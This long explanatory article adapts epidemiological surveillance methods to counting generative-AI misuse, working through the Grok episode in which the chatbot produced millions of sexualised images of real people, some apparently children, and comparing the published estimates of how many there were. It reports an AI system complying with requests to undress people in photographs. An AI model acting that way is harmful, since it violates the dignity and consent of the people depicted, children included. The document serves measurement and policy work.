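# Estimating how often generative AI is misused, with methods from disease surveillance

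## What disease surveillance measures, and why AI misuse is hard to count

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to make fake nude pictures of classmates, imitate a relative's voice in a phone scam, or produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Misuse is any use of a generative model that harms others or breaks the law or the provider's rules. These standards only partly overlap, so an estimate of misuse means little unless it is clear which standard was used.

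A regulator may need to know how common one kind of misuse is and whether it is rising. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a regulator who wants to know how widely people use a particular downloadable model to make CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual or nude pictures of an adult who did not agree to them), in order to decide where to step in first. Hotlines already count reports, companies count banned accounts, web-traffic firms count visits, and pollsters count people who say they have been targeted. Each number covers part of the problem, and usually nobody knows how large a part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most evidence on harm from AI-made content still comes from incident databases, with little systematic measurement of whole populations.

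Epidemiologists, who study how disease is distributed in populations, have worked with fragmentary data like these for decades. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), a World Bank handbook edited by Jamison, Breman, Measham and others, defines surveillance as the continuous collection and interpretation of health data for people who can act on it. The data are nearly always incomplete, and much of the work is estimating how much is missing.

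### The surveillance pyramid

For a stomach infection such as salmonella, the bottom of the pyramid is everyone who carries the infection, including some who feel nothing and never find out. The next level is the people with symptoms, most of whom stay at home until it passes. A smaller group sees a doctor, who tests only some of them, and the test may miss the organism. Somebody then has to report the positive result to the public health agency, which does not always happen. The national statistics include only the cases that got through every step.

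*Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an agency has 1,000 reported cases. If 55% of the infected people who seek care end up in the statistics, about 1,800 sought care. If 60% of people with symptoms seek care, about 3,000 had symptoms. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections. The multiplier at each step is 1 divided by that step's share, a rule that *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* also applies. The agency therefore recorded about 30% of infections (0.55 × 0.60 × 0.90).

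Real pyramids can be much steeper. *An Ontology to Improve Transparency in Case Definition and Increase Case Finding* gives figures from IID2, a British study of infectious intestinal disease. Researchers found 274 cases per 1,000 person-years in the community (a person-year is one person followed for one year), of which 17.7, or about one in fifteen, reached primary care.

The researchers could calculate that ratio because they had counted illness in the community, at the bottom of the pyramid. They recruited volunteers, asked them every week about diarrhoea and vomiting, and requested a stool sample from anyone who had been ill. Such a study is expensive, and its results go out of date. The protocol for its successor, *The Third Study of Infectious Intestinal Disease (IID3 Study) in the Community*, lists recalibrating the national surveillance figures among its aims. AI misuse has no test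 comparable to the stool sample. Researchers can ask people whether someone has made a fake nude of them, but people can only report the images they know about.

### The same pyramid for misuse

AI-made sexual images can be arranged in a similar pyramid. Its base is every image someone attempts to make, and the levels above are the images that are produced, shared, noticed, reported and, at the top, included in published figures. The numbers in this table are invented only to show the arithmetic.

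| Level | Images (illustration) | What drops out before the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 10,000 | Requests that the model refuses or a filter blocks |
| Produced | 6,000 | Images that the maker keeps private |
| Shared | 1,800 | Images that no victim, bystander or moderator recognises as abuse |
| Noticed | 720 | Cases where the victim tells nobody, or finds nowhere to report |
| Reported | 180 | Reports that the recipient cannot confirm or does not release |
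| Published | 90 | |

The 90 published cases are 1.5% of the total if a case is any image that somebody produced, and 5% if it is an image that somebody shared. The multiplier is about 67 under the first definition and 20 under the second. Disease surveillance has a milder version of this problem, since one can count all infections or only illnesses. For misuse, the choice of which level to count often follows the law, which varies. Mai and colleagues explain that England and Wales criminalise both making and sharing NCII. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act covers distribution and leaves creation to the states.

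Some reports also skip levels of the misuse pyramid. A company whose filter catches CSAM on its own servers can report it before anyone has shared it or any victim has noticed. US law requires platforms to report CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, the hotline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If a total mixes these reports with reports from victims, no single multiplier can convert it into an estimate of actual misuse, because each reporting route misses a different share of cases.

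### The terms, and one equation

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that meets the case definition (the written rule for which events count) in a stated period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Incidence is the number of new cases in a period, such as the fake nudes that pupils in one school district make during a term. Prevalence can rise while incidence stays flat. If users add 100 abusive images to a gallery every month and nobody deletes any, incidence is constant, but the total number of images keeps growing.

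The denominator is the population that the cases are divided by. For example, 500 abusive conversations are 5% of 10,000 conversations but 0.005% of 10 million.

In Murray and Cohen's *Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2016), surveillance is passive when health workers send in reports and the agency processes them, and active when the agency's staff look for cases themselves, for instance by visiting hospitals and reading records. A hotline that waits for victims to call is passive. A researcher who inspects a random sample of a week's uploads to an image board is doing active surveillance, which finds more cases but is more expensive.

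A sentinel source is a small, fixed set of sites, accounts or samples that someone monitors in the same way over time, such as twenty public chat channels checked every month against the same written rule. Murray and Cohen note that most sentinel hospitals have no defined population around them, so they provide case counts but no denominator for calculating rates. They can still show a trend if the population and its habits of seeking care stay stable. That stability is hard to assume for chat channels, whose members can leave overnight. Sentinel systems are also poor at detecting rare events, including the early appearance of something new.

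Ascertainment is the share of true cases that a source records. If a provider's staff find 200 of the 1,000 accounts that used its model for fraud, ascertainment is 20%. (Gibbons and colleagues use "under-ascertainment" more narrowly, for people who never seek care, and "underreporting" for cases lost after that. The broad sense covers both.) It gives the identity on which most estimation methods rest:

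recorded cases = true cases × ascertainment

A single count cannot reveal both the true number of cases and ascertainment, the share of cases that are recorded. Suppose a hypothetical hotline records 10% of cases in its first year, and its count rises from 1,000 to 2,000 the next year. True cases could have doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 with ascertainment unchanged, stayed at 10,000 while ascertainment rose to 20%, or fallen to about 6,700 if ascertainment tripled. This ambiguity is common. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same difficulty arises with cyberattacks, where an observed increase could reflect help from AI or better detection.

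The identity does offer one consolation. If ascertainment is unknown but constant, it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, and the trend survives even though the level does not. Unfortunately ascertainment tends to move just when people care most about the trend. Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger share of cases to come to light in outbreak years, when media coverage and awareness campaigns send more people to the doctor. A wave of news stories about fake nudes in schools could plausibly do the same to a hotline. (The identity also assumes that every recorded case is genuine. False alarms add a further term.)

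### Who can see what

A company that runs its own model on its own servers has the best view of the lowest levels, because it can see requests as they arrive, including the ones it blocks. It sees little of what happens to an image after the user downloads it, and nothing of what the same user does with a competitor's product. Social media platforms see images being shared but rarely learn how they were made. Hotline staff see only what people choose to send them. Victims know things that no company does, such as who made the image and how far it spread at school, but many never discover the image, and others stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Web traffic firms can estimate visits to nudify sites, which turn clothed photographs into fake nudes, but visit counts don't show how many images were made.

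Misuse is hardest to count for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model file for anyone to download and run. Developers can't see how a model is used after it is downloaded. According to Mai and colleagues, only indirect evidence remains: download counts on hosting platforms, declared links between models, and example images that users upload. Much of this is self-reported and easy to falsify, and it disappears when a model moves to a private forum or a file-sharing site. Some developers require contact details before download, so they know who has the model but not what that person does with it. Police may learn more, but only after seizing a suspect's device. If an image on the device carries a watermark (a hidden signal that marks it as one model's output), investigators can infer which model made it.

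Even that clue is often missing, because a model on a private computer need not add a watermark. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can also strip out labelling built into the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse". For images that someone makes at home with such a model and never shares, ascertainment is close to zero, and if the count is zero, multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero.

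### Studying smoking from cigarette buyers

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) criticize company data more generally in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*. Most knowledge of AI use comes from interaction logs, app telemetry and web traffic, which cover only active users and have no population denominator. They argue that studying AI's health effects this way is like studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes.

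The comparison between company logs and cigarette sales records was made about health, with examples such as depression among teenagers who use chatbots, so it needs some adjustment before it fits misuse. The objection to logs doesn't apply when a company wants to know what share of its own conversations break its own rules, because its customers are the right population. It does apply to the regulator's question, and in one respect it is probably stronger for misuse. The victim of a fake nude may never have opened the app, so she can be missing from its logs as passive smokers are missing from sales records. One company's logs also cover only that company, and a customer it bans can move to another.

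Access to data is a separate problem. Parikh and colleagues observe that AI companies control the data needed to study their own products, whereas in environmental and pharmaceutical research, government-mandated reporting gives outsiders independent access.

Population surveys supply the missing denominator. Parikh and colleagues use a survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But surveys can miss people whose behavior differs from everyone else's. British household surveys, for example, leave out people in prisons, hostels, care homes and temporary accommodation. In *How much does the absence of the 'hidden population' … underestimate smoking prevalence?*, Beard, Shahab and colleagues (2025) estimate that this group includes about 1.9 million adults, of whom 58% to 66% smoke. Including them raises the 2022 smoking rate from 12.9% to between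 14.5% and 14.8%. A small group can shift a national figure if its rate is high enough, so a survey of AI misuse could produce too low an estimate if the heaviest misusers decline to take part.

Until recently, few people had tried to measure AI misuse. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies on narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI-made content from human work. They don't show how often people misuse models outside the laboratory. Participants in a workshop that Lai and colleagues ran alongside the review settled on four questions for any serious attempt at measurement: how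 to detect AI-made content, what baseline to compare against, how controlled or sprawling the system is, and what else influences it. Researchers have since done more, and Mai and colleagues cite studies of model marketplaces, nudify services and the forums where people request fake nudes.

### Where the comparison with disease is weak

Bacteria evolve, but people who misuse models can also read surveillance reports and change their behavior in response. Mai and colleagues warn that publishing a detector, or even the signal it relies on, lets offenders act to evade it. Publishing a measurement method can therefore lower ascertainment, the share of cases that are detected. If a study names the tags that abusive models carry on a hosting site, and uploaders then stop using those tags, next year's count will fall whether or not abuse did. Keeping the method secret avoids this, but then nobody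 outside can check the result.

Definitions of AI misuse are also less settled than definitions of disease. Laboratories in Manchester and Ohio can confirm salmonella with the same test, but whether an AI-made image counts as a case may depend on where it is and who appears in it. An intimate picture of an invented adult is not NCII, because it depicts no real person who could consent, and Mai and colleagues find no agreed standard for how closely a face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. A photorealistic picture of an invented child is illegal in England and Wales. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic imagery of this kind is protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Murray and Cohen advise applying imperfect case definitions consistently throughout the surveillance period, which makes counts within one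 series comparable over time but does not make them comparable with counts from other sources.

A patient usually has one episode of salmonella at a time, but a person with an image model can produce thousands of pictures in a weekend. If 990 misusers make two images each and another ten make 5,000 each, the total is 51,980 images, and those ten people made 96% of them. Suppose a researcher draws a random sample of 100 of these 1,000 misusers, counts their images exactly and multiplies by ten. About 35% of the time, the sample contains none of the ten heaviest users, and the estimate is 2,000 images. With one of them in the sample the estimate is 51,980, and with two it is 101,960. These estimates differ because of chance in who was sampled, not because the researcher made a mistake. The same sample would give a usable estimate of how many misusers had made at least two images, so counts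 of people and counts of images need different samples and deserve different degrees of trust.

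## Deciding what counts as a case and what to divide by

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok replies from a public account, so anyone could see the altered pictures. By the end of January, three organisations had estimated the share of Grok's images that were sexualised at 41%, 53% and 65%. Researchers who examined conversations from February and March arrived at 3%. Much of that spread comes from what each group chose to count and what it divided by.

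### Suspected, probable and confirmed

According to *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a case definition has criteria for person, place, time and clinical features. For example, a case could be a student at a particular high school who develops a fever and cough between 4 and 24 January 2023. Many definitions also have tiers for how certain the diagnosis is.

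The 1996 US definition of measles, given in the CDC training text *Lesson 1*, has three tiers. A suspected case is any fever with a rash. A probable case has a generalised rash for at least three days, a temperature of at least 101°F, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes, but no useful test result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case has either a positive laboratory test, or the full set of symptoms and a link to another confirmed case. When test results arrive, a patient can move up a tier or stop being counted as a case.

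Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness of unknown cause, has no laboratory test, so doctors confirm it from at least five days of fever, four out of five listed signs and the lack of a more reasonable explanation. AI misuse has no laboratory test either, but a definition for sexualised images of real people can likewise rest on things an investigator can observe. Here is one possible version for adults, for which the place and time could be "public replies by Grok's account on X, 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026".

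| Question | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the image show? | A photorealistic person who is nude, in underwear or swimwear, or in a sexual pose | Same | Same |
| Is the person real? | Unknown | The user supplied a photograph or a name | The person, or someone who knows them, recognises them |
| Did the user ask for it? | Unknown | The request was for the sexualising change | Same |
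| Was consent absent? | Unknown | The user refers to the person as someone else | The person says they did not agree |
| Did anyone share it? | Record yes, no or unknown | Same | Same |

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), quotes a woman who replied on 5 January to a sexualised picture of herself, saying she had not given permission. The picture would be a confirmed case. Under the measles rule about links, once she confirms one image, other sexualised pictures of her that the same user requested can also count as confirmed, and nobody has to show her each one.

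Few cases would reach the top tier. In a large outbreak, officials permanently leave some patients in the lower tiers because testing everyone with obvious chickenpox wastes money. Nobody is going to contact everyone who appears in several million pictures either, so most of the count would have to come from the probable tier.

Its test for consent comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), the Delft University of Technology study behind the 3%. The researchers could not tell who was typing, so they looked at how users described the person in the picture. In 1,469 conversations the user wrote about someone else, and in 57 the user claimed to be the person depicted. This is only a proxy for consent, since a woman can let a friend edit her photograph, and a stranger can pretend to be her.

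For children, the case definition uses apparent age instead of consent. It needs an exact cut-off, because "under 18" and "18 or younger" are different groups.

Sharing has its own row because the law treats it inconsistently. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the British regulator Ofcom could investigate whether X let people see and share illegal images, but not the use of Grok to create them. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, argues against making wide distribution a condition of the crime. An investigator who records sharing separately can count cases under a rule that requires it or one that doesn't.

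The definition also needs instructions for doubtful cases. When Fontana and colleagues compared their own judgements on the same conversations, they disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the same person appeared before and after the edit, and whether the result was intimate. Sometimes the original photograph had disappeared. A workable rule is to keep a case in the lower tier when evidence is missing. Some harms will fall outside the definition. For example, AI Forensics mentions images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which the first row of the table would not cover.

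### The Grok estimates side by side

The highest January figure comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, of which 101 probably showed children. The center scaled these counts up to 3,002,712 and 23,338 across the 4.6 million images that Grok posted. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The earliest figure comes from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for AI Forensics, which found people in minimal attire in 53% of images.

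| Estimate | What counted | Dates | Sample and unit | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Photorealistic person in a sexual situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 random images | GPT-4.1-mini, plus a manual check of all images of children | 65%; children 0.5% |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 1 to 7 Jan, scaled to 31 Dec to 8 Jan | 525,000 images | Two AI models, plus a manual check of a selection | At least 41% |
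| Bouchaud | Person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 images | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plus a manual check of 100 images | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | User explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | Qwen3.5, plus one person's check of everything it flagged | 2.94% to 3.05% |

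The three January figures are similar once they all count only women, as the newspaper's does. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which reduces the 53% figure to 43%. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* puts the center's count of women at almost two million, which is at most 43% of 4.6 million. By this rough calculation from the published figures, the three groups got between 41% and 43%, despite using different samples and classifiers. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the dates differ and "minimal attire" is not quite the same as "sexualised".

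### How much of the difference could be chance

Any random sample may contain slightly too many or too few cases. If a share p of n randomly chosen images are cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If researchers drew many samples and built a range this way each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For the center's main figure, p is 0.65 and n is 20,000. The square root is 0.0034 and the margin is 0.0066, or about 0.7 percentage points either way. Scaled up, the range is 2.97 to 3.03 million images.

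The children's figure is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images. The same formula gives a range of 0.41% to 0.60%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. When cases are rare, the margin of error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of cases found, which is 20% for 101 cases. To get it down to 10%, the center would have needed about 400 cases, and so a sample of about 80,000 images.

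A larger sample would have done little to improve the main figure. Conger and colleagues analysed 26 times as many images as the center, which would give a margin of error of about 0.13 percentage points if they chose the images at random. But their figure is 24 points lower, mostly because they left out men and children. The children's figure also depends on the definition used. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the center separately estimated about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. A definition that did not require photorealism would raise the children's total by about 42%, twice the margin of error.

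The formula covers only sampling error. It leaves out classifier mistakes and any error in the total that the share is multiplied by. Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, and a mistake in that figure would carry over into the 1.8 million estimate. Small manual checks have sampling error too. Bouchaud reports that an examination of 100 images confirmed the fractions, but a sample of 100 can only estimate a share near one half to within about ten percentage points.

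### The case against the largest figure, and for it

The center looked at the finished images, not the requests or the original photographs, so according to The Independent, it could not say how many were edits of existing pictures, how many of the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone. If a swimwear model asked Grok to brighten the sky in her own beach photograph, the result would count as one of the 3 million. In the tiers above, all 3 million are suspected cases.

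Later accounts often dropped this qualification. On the day of publication, AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) still noted that the center had not said how many images lacked consent. But the next day's entry in an international database of AI incidents, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), has a machine-written summary that calls all 3 million non-consensual. The figure for children also changed. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images. The center had counted sexualised images of people who looked clearly under 18, including some in swimwear, and that criterion is not a legal test for CSAM. "At least" is also too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of a range that starts at about 19,000.

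The best argument for a broad definition is speed. Health officials who fear plague or anthrax want to hear about every possible case at once and accept that many will turn out to be something else. The CDC's definition of a suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which also covers measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Investigators usually start with a loose definition and tighten it later, according to lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh. The first definition of SARS, in March 2003, relied on symptoms plus contact with a patient or travel to an affected area. The CDC added laboratory criteria within weeks, after scientists identified the virus.

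AI Forensics had good reason to work quickly. Bouchaud collected the data on 2 January and the organisation published on 5 January, four days before X limited image generation to paying subscribers. A model can check in seconds whether a picture shows someone in a bikini, whereas a person needs several minutes to find the original photograph and read the thread. The center had less reason to hurry, since it published on 22 January, after X had brought in both of its main restrictions.

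By then there was time for a second step. The center could have picked 400 of its 12,995 sexualised images at random and read the request behind each one. Suppose, as an illustration, that 240 of the 400 met the probable definition. That is 60%, with a margin of about 5 points, so the center could have reported 3 million suspected cases and about 1.8 million probable ones. It would have been a few days' work, though unpleasant. (Fontana and colleagues had only one person review their flagged conversations, to limit how many people had to see them.)

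AI Forensics also defends broad definitions in its policy brief, which argues that laws restricted to "sexually explicit" material miss real harm, such as a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. This is a good argument for including swimwear, but it doesn't justify ignoring consent, since that harm depends on the woman not having agreed.

### Why 65% and 3% do not show a twentyfold fall

Fontana and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether prevalence rose or fell, because they began collecting after the January restrictions and have no comparable earlier sample. The two headline figures therefore do not establish that X had nearly solved the problem by March. The researchers also counted conversations rather than images, and only conversations where the user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and got it.

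To measure the fall, one would need to know how many of the January images met the February definition, and nobody has published that number. Suppose that 650 of every 1,000 images in early January were sexualised, as the center found, and that each image counts as one conversation. If 400 of them met the stricter definition, the rate fell about thirteenfold, from 40% to 3%. If only 60 did, it halved, from 6% to 3%. AI Forensics' own series is better evidence of a fall. In it, the share of images with people in minimal attire went from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

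Honest estimates of the same episode can differ widely. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a "conservative" estimate by the AI-detection company Copyleaks of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. The center's average was 190 a minute. Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual, in the part of the stream it could observe, on a day when the craze was just beginning. The effects of these three differences can't be separated using the published figures.

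### Images, conversations, users or people

Even professionals can easily get the denominator wrong. The CDC's training text reports that Pennsylvania had more births than Delaware in 2003 (140,660 against 11,264) but a lower birth rate (11.4 per 1,000 against 13.8). It mislabels these as rates per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. At 13.8 per 1,000, 11,264 births would require about 816,000 such women, which is roughly Delaware's entire population.

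The share of images that are sexualised helps someone judge whether a model's filters work, because it describes what the model produces, but it does not measure volume. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk promoted the feature on 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. If the sexualised share had stayed at 50% throughout, the number of sexualised images would still have risen fourteenfold. A moderation team deciding how many people to hire therefore also needs the count.

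Conversations are a better unit for designing safeguards that look at more than one message, because users often reach a sexualised picture through a series of small edits. The rate still depends on which conversations are counted. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05% of the analysable conversations in which Grok produced an image. They had collected about 2.04 million conversations, most of them without any image, and the same cases make up 0.07% of that total. Both figures are correct, so X could publish the smaller one and its critics the larger. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore always state the denominator.

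For decisions about accounts, the natural denominator is the number of users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, 4.2% of those in the data who had asked for an image. Nine of them accounted for about a fifth of all cases, so closing their accounts might have prevented more misuse than a modest improvement to the filter, at least until they opened new ones. The percentage of users found misusing Grok depends on how long the researchers watch. Someone who misuses it once a month will show up in almost any two-month study that covers every request, but in only about a quarter of one-week studies. Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of public conversations, so some of the other 95.8% had probably made such requests too.

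None of these units gives the number of victims. According to the Pittsburgh notes, the CDC uses "case" for an instance of a disease and "case-patient" for the person who has it. Image counts need the same distinction, because one person can appear in hundreds of pictures and one picture can show several people. A victims' helpline or a compensation scheme would need the number of people depicted, and a school could divide that number by the number of pupils enrolled. The whole of X has no obvious denominator, since almost anyone with a photograph online could become a target.

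None of the four Grok estimates includes a count of distinct people. The closest comparison in Conger and colleagues' article is a forum for sexual deepfake videos that closed in 2025. Researchers had found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people there, or about eleven each. At that ratio, 3 million images would show about 265,000 people. But the ratio could easily be different for Grok. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures, and a user who alters a classmate's picture can add a new victim with a single image.

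## Correcting for detectors that make mistakes

All four Grok estimates used an AI model to decide which images or conversations counted as cases, because sorting so many by hand would have taken too long. A detector like this misses some cases and flags some harmless items. Researchers who know how often it makes each mistake can correct the count.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are true cases. The formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* show that positive predictive value depends on how common the cases are as well as on the detector. When cases are rare, most of the items flagged by even a very accurate detector can be false alarms.

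Suppose that 1 in 10,000 chatbot conversations is misuse, and that the provider runs a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity on a million conversations. There are 100 true cases, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 1,000. Only 95 of the 1,095 flags are true cases, so the detector's positive predictive value is 9%. If 1 in 10 conversations were misuse, the same detector would have a positive predictive value of 99%.

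### From flags back to cases

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that every flag is either a true case or a false alarm:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

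flagged share = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear if there were no cases. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder, mainly to make up for missed cases. In the illustration, the flagged share is 0.001095. Subtracting 0.001 leaves 0.000095, and dividing by 0.949 gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate.

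The estimate is correct only because the assumed specificity was exactly right. If the true specificity is 99.89%, the detector raises about 1,195 flags. A provider that still assumes 99.9% will then estimate 205 cases per million, about double the true figure, because of an error of 0.01 percentage points. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the true sensitivity is 90% rather than the assumed 95%, the estimate is only about 5% too low.

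By the margin-of-error formula from the previous section, measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless. Even then, the error in the estimated misuse rate could be as large as the estimate itself.

Medical researchers often have far fewer known non-cases than that. Edwards and colleagues correct an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the same rapid test had caught 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95% range runs from below zero to nearly 10%. The standard error is the square root of this variance:

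variance = [f(1 − f)/n + Se(1 − Se)p²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share, p the corrected prevalence and n the number of people in the survey. The validation study measured the sensitivity, Se, on m known cases and the specificity, Sp, on r known non-cases. The term for the 32 uninfected people contributes about 80% of the variance in this example. When cases are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to 1, so extra known non-cases usually improve the estimate more than extra known cases.

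When a detector flags few enough conversations, people can read all of them and remove the false alarms, so the estimate no longer depends on knowing the specificity. In the illustration, staff would read the 1,095 flagged conversations, keep the 95 true cases and divide by the sensitivity to get 100. The Delft study of Grok used the first half of this approach, the manual review.

### How the Delft researchers counted

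Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the researcher access provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. Together, the accounts collected about 60,000 conversations a day. This probably broke X's rules, as they acknowledge.

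The sample is not quite random because each visit collected about the same number of conversations whether X was busy or quiet. A conversation at a quiet hour was therefore more likely to be selected than one at a busy hour. If people misuse Grok more at some hours than others, this would shift the estimate somewhat.

Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of the conversations. For 1,436 of these, the researchers could no longer retrieve the pictures, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had taken them down. Moderators presumably remove abusive pictures more often than harmless ones, so the conversations with missing pictures may include a higher proportion of cases than the rest. If all 1,436 were cases, the prevalence would be 5.8% instead of 3.05%.

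That left 50,041 conversations. The Qwen3.5 model classified each by whether the user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok complied. It labeled 2,643 as meeting both criteria. One researcher then read all of these and confirmed 1,526, so the positive predictive value was 58%. Leaving out the 57 confirmed conversations in which users claimed to be the person depicted gives the study's lower figure, 2.94% of the 50,041.

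Misuse appeared throughout the five weeks, with a daily share mostly in the low single digits and one peak slightly above 6%. Of the 839 users responsible, 669 had one confirmed case each, and the other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases. Most conversations (86%) targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Qwen3.5 classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model's labels for people's public roles matched the researchers' labels only 52% of the time.

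Three quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, such as a change of clothes and a change of pose. This makes misuse hard to detect, since a request to change someone's outfit is harmless in many other conversations.

### The cases nobody looked at

Reading the flagged conversations removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases that Qwen3.5 failed to flag. Fontana and colleagues argue that these are probably few, because the model's recall was 0.985 for the first question and 0.983 for the second. They estimated recall from 200 conversations, 100 chosen at random from those flagged and 100 from those not flagged. Three of the researchers labelled each conversation independently, and the majority label counted as correct.

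Each recall figure is consistent with a single miss. For example, 65 out of 66 is 0.985, and 58 out of 59 is 0.983. A miss on either question leaves a conversation unflagged, so the miss must have been among the 100 unflagged conversations in the check. Those 100 were sampled from 47,398, so each represents 474 conversations, while each flagged conversation in the check represents only 26. The table uses the published figures to weight the check's results to the full data, and assumes that the one miss was a true case.

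| | In the 200 checked | Weighted to all 50,041 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, true case | 58 | 1,526 |
| Flagged, not a case | 42 | 1,117 |
| Unflagged, true case | 1 | 474 |
| Unflagged, not a case | 99 | 46,924 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 76% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |

By this estimate there were about 2,000 cases, a prevalence of 4.0%. The uncertainty is large because the estimate depends on a single miss. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts the prevalence between 3.1% and 8.2%.

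A recall of 0.98 is much less reassuring than it seems. The researchers scored the two questions separately, and a conversation is a case only if both answers are yes, so the check could contain no missed cases, one or two. With two, the best estimate would be 4.9%. With none, it would stay at 3.05%, though the true prevalence could still be as high as 6.5% given chance variation. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably misses some cases and that their check doesn't show how labelling errors affect the final figures. The single reviewer may also have confirmed some conversations wrongly, and correcting for that would lower the estimate.

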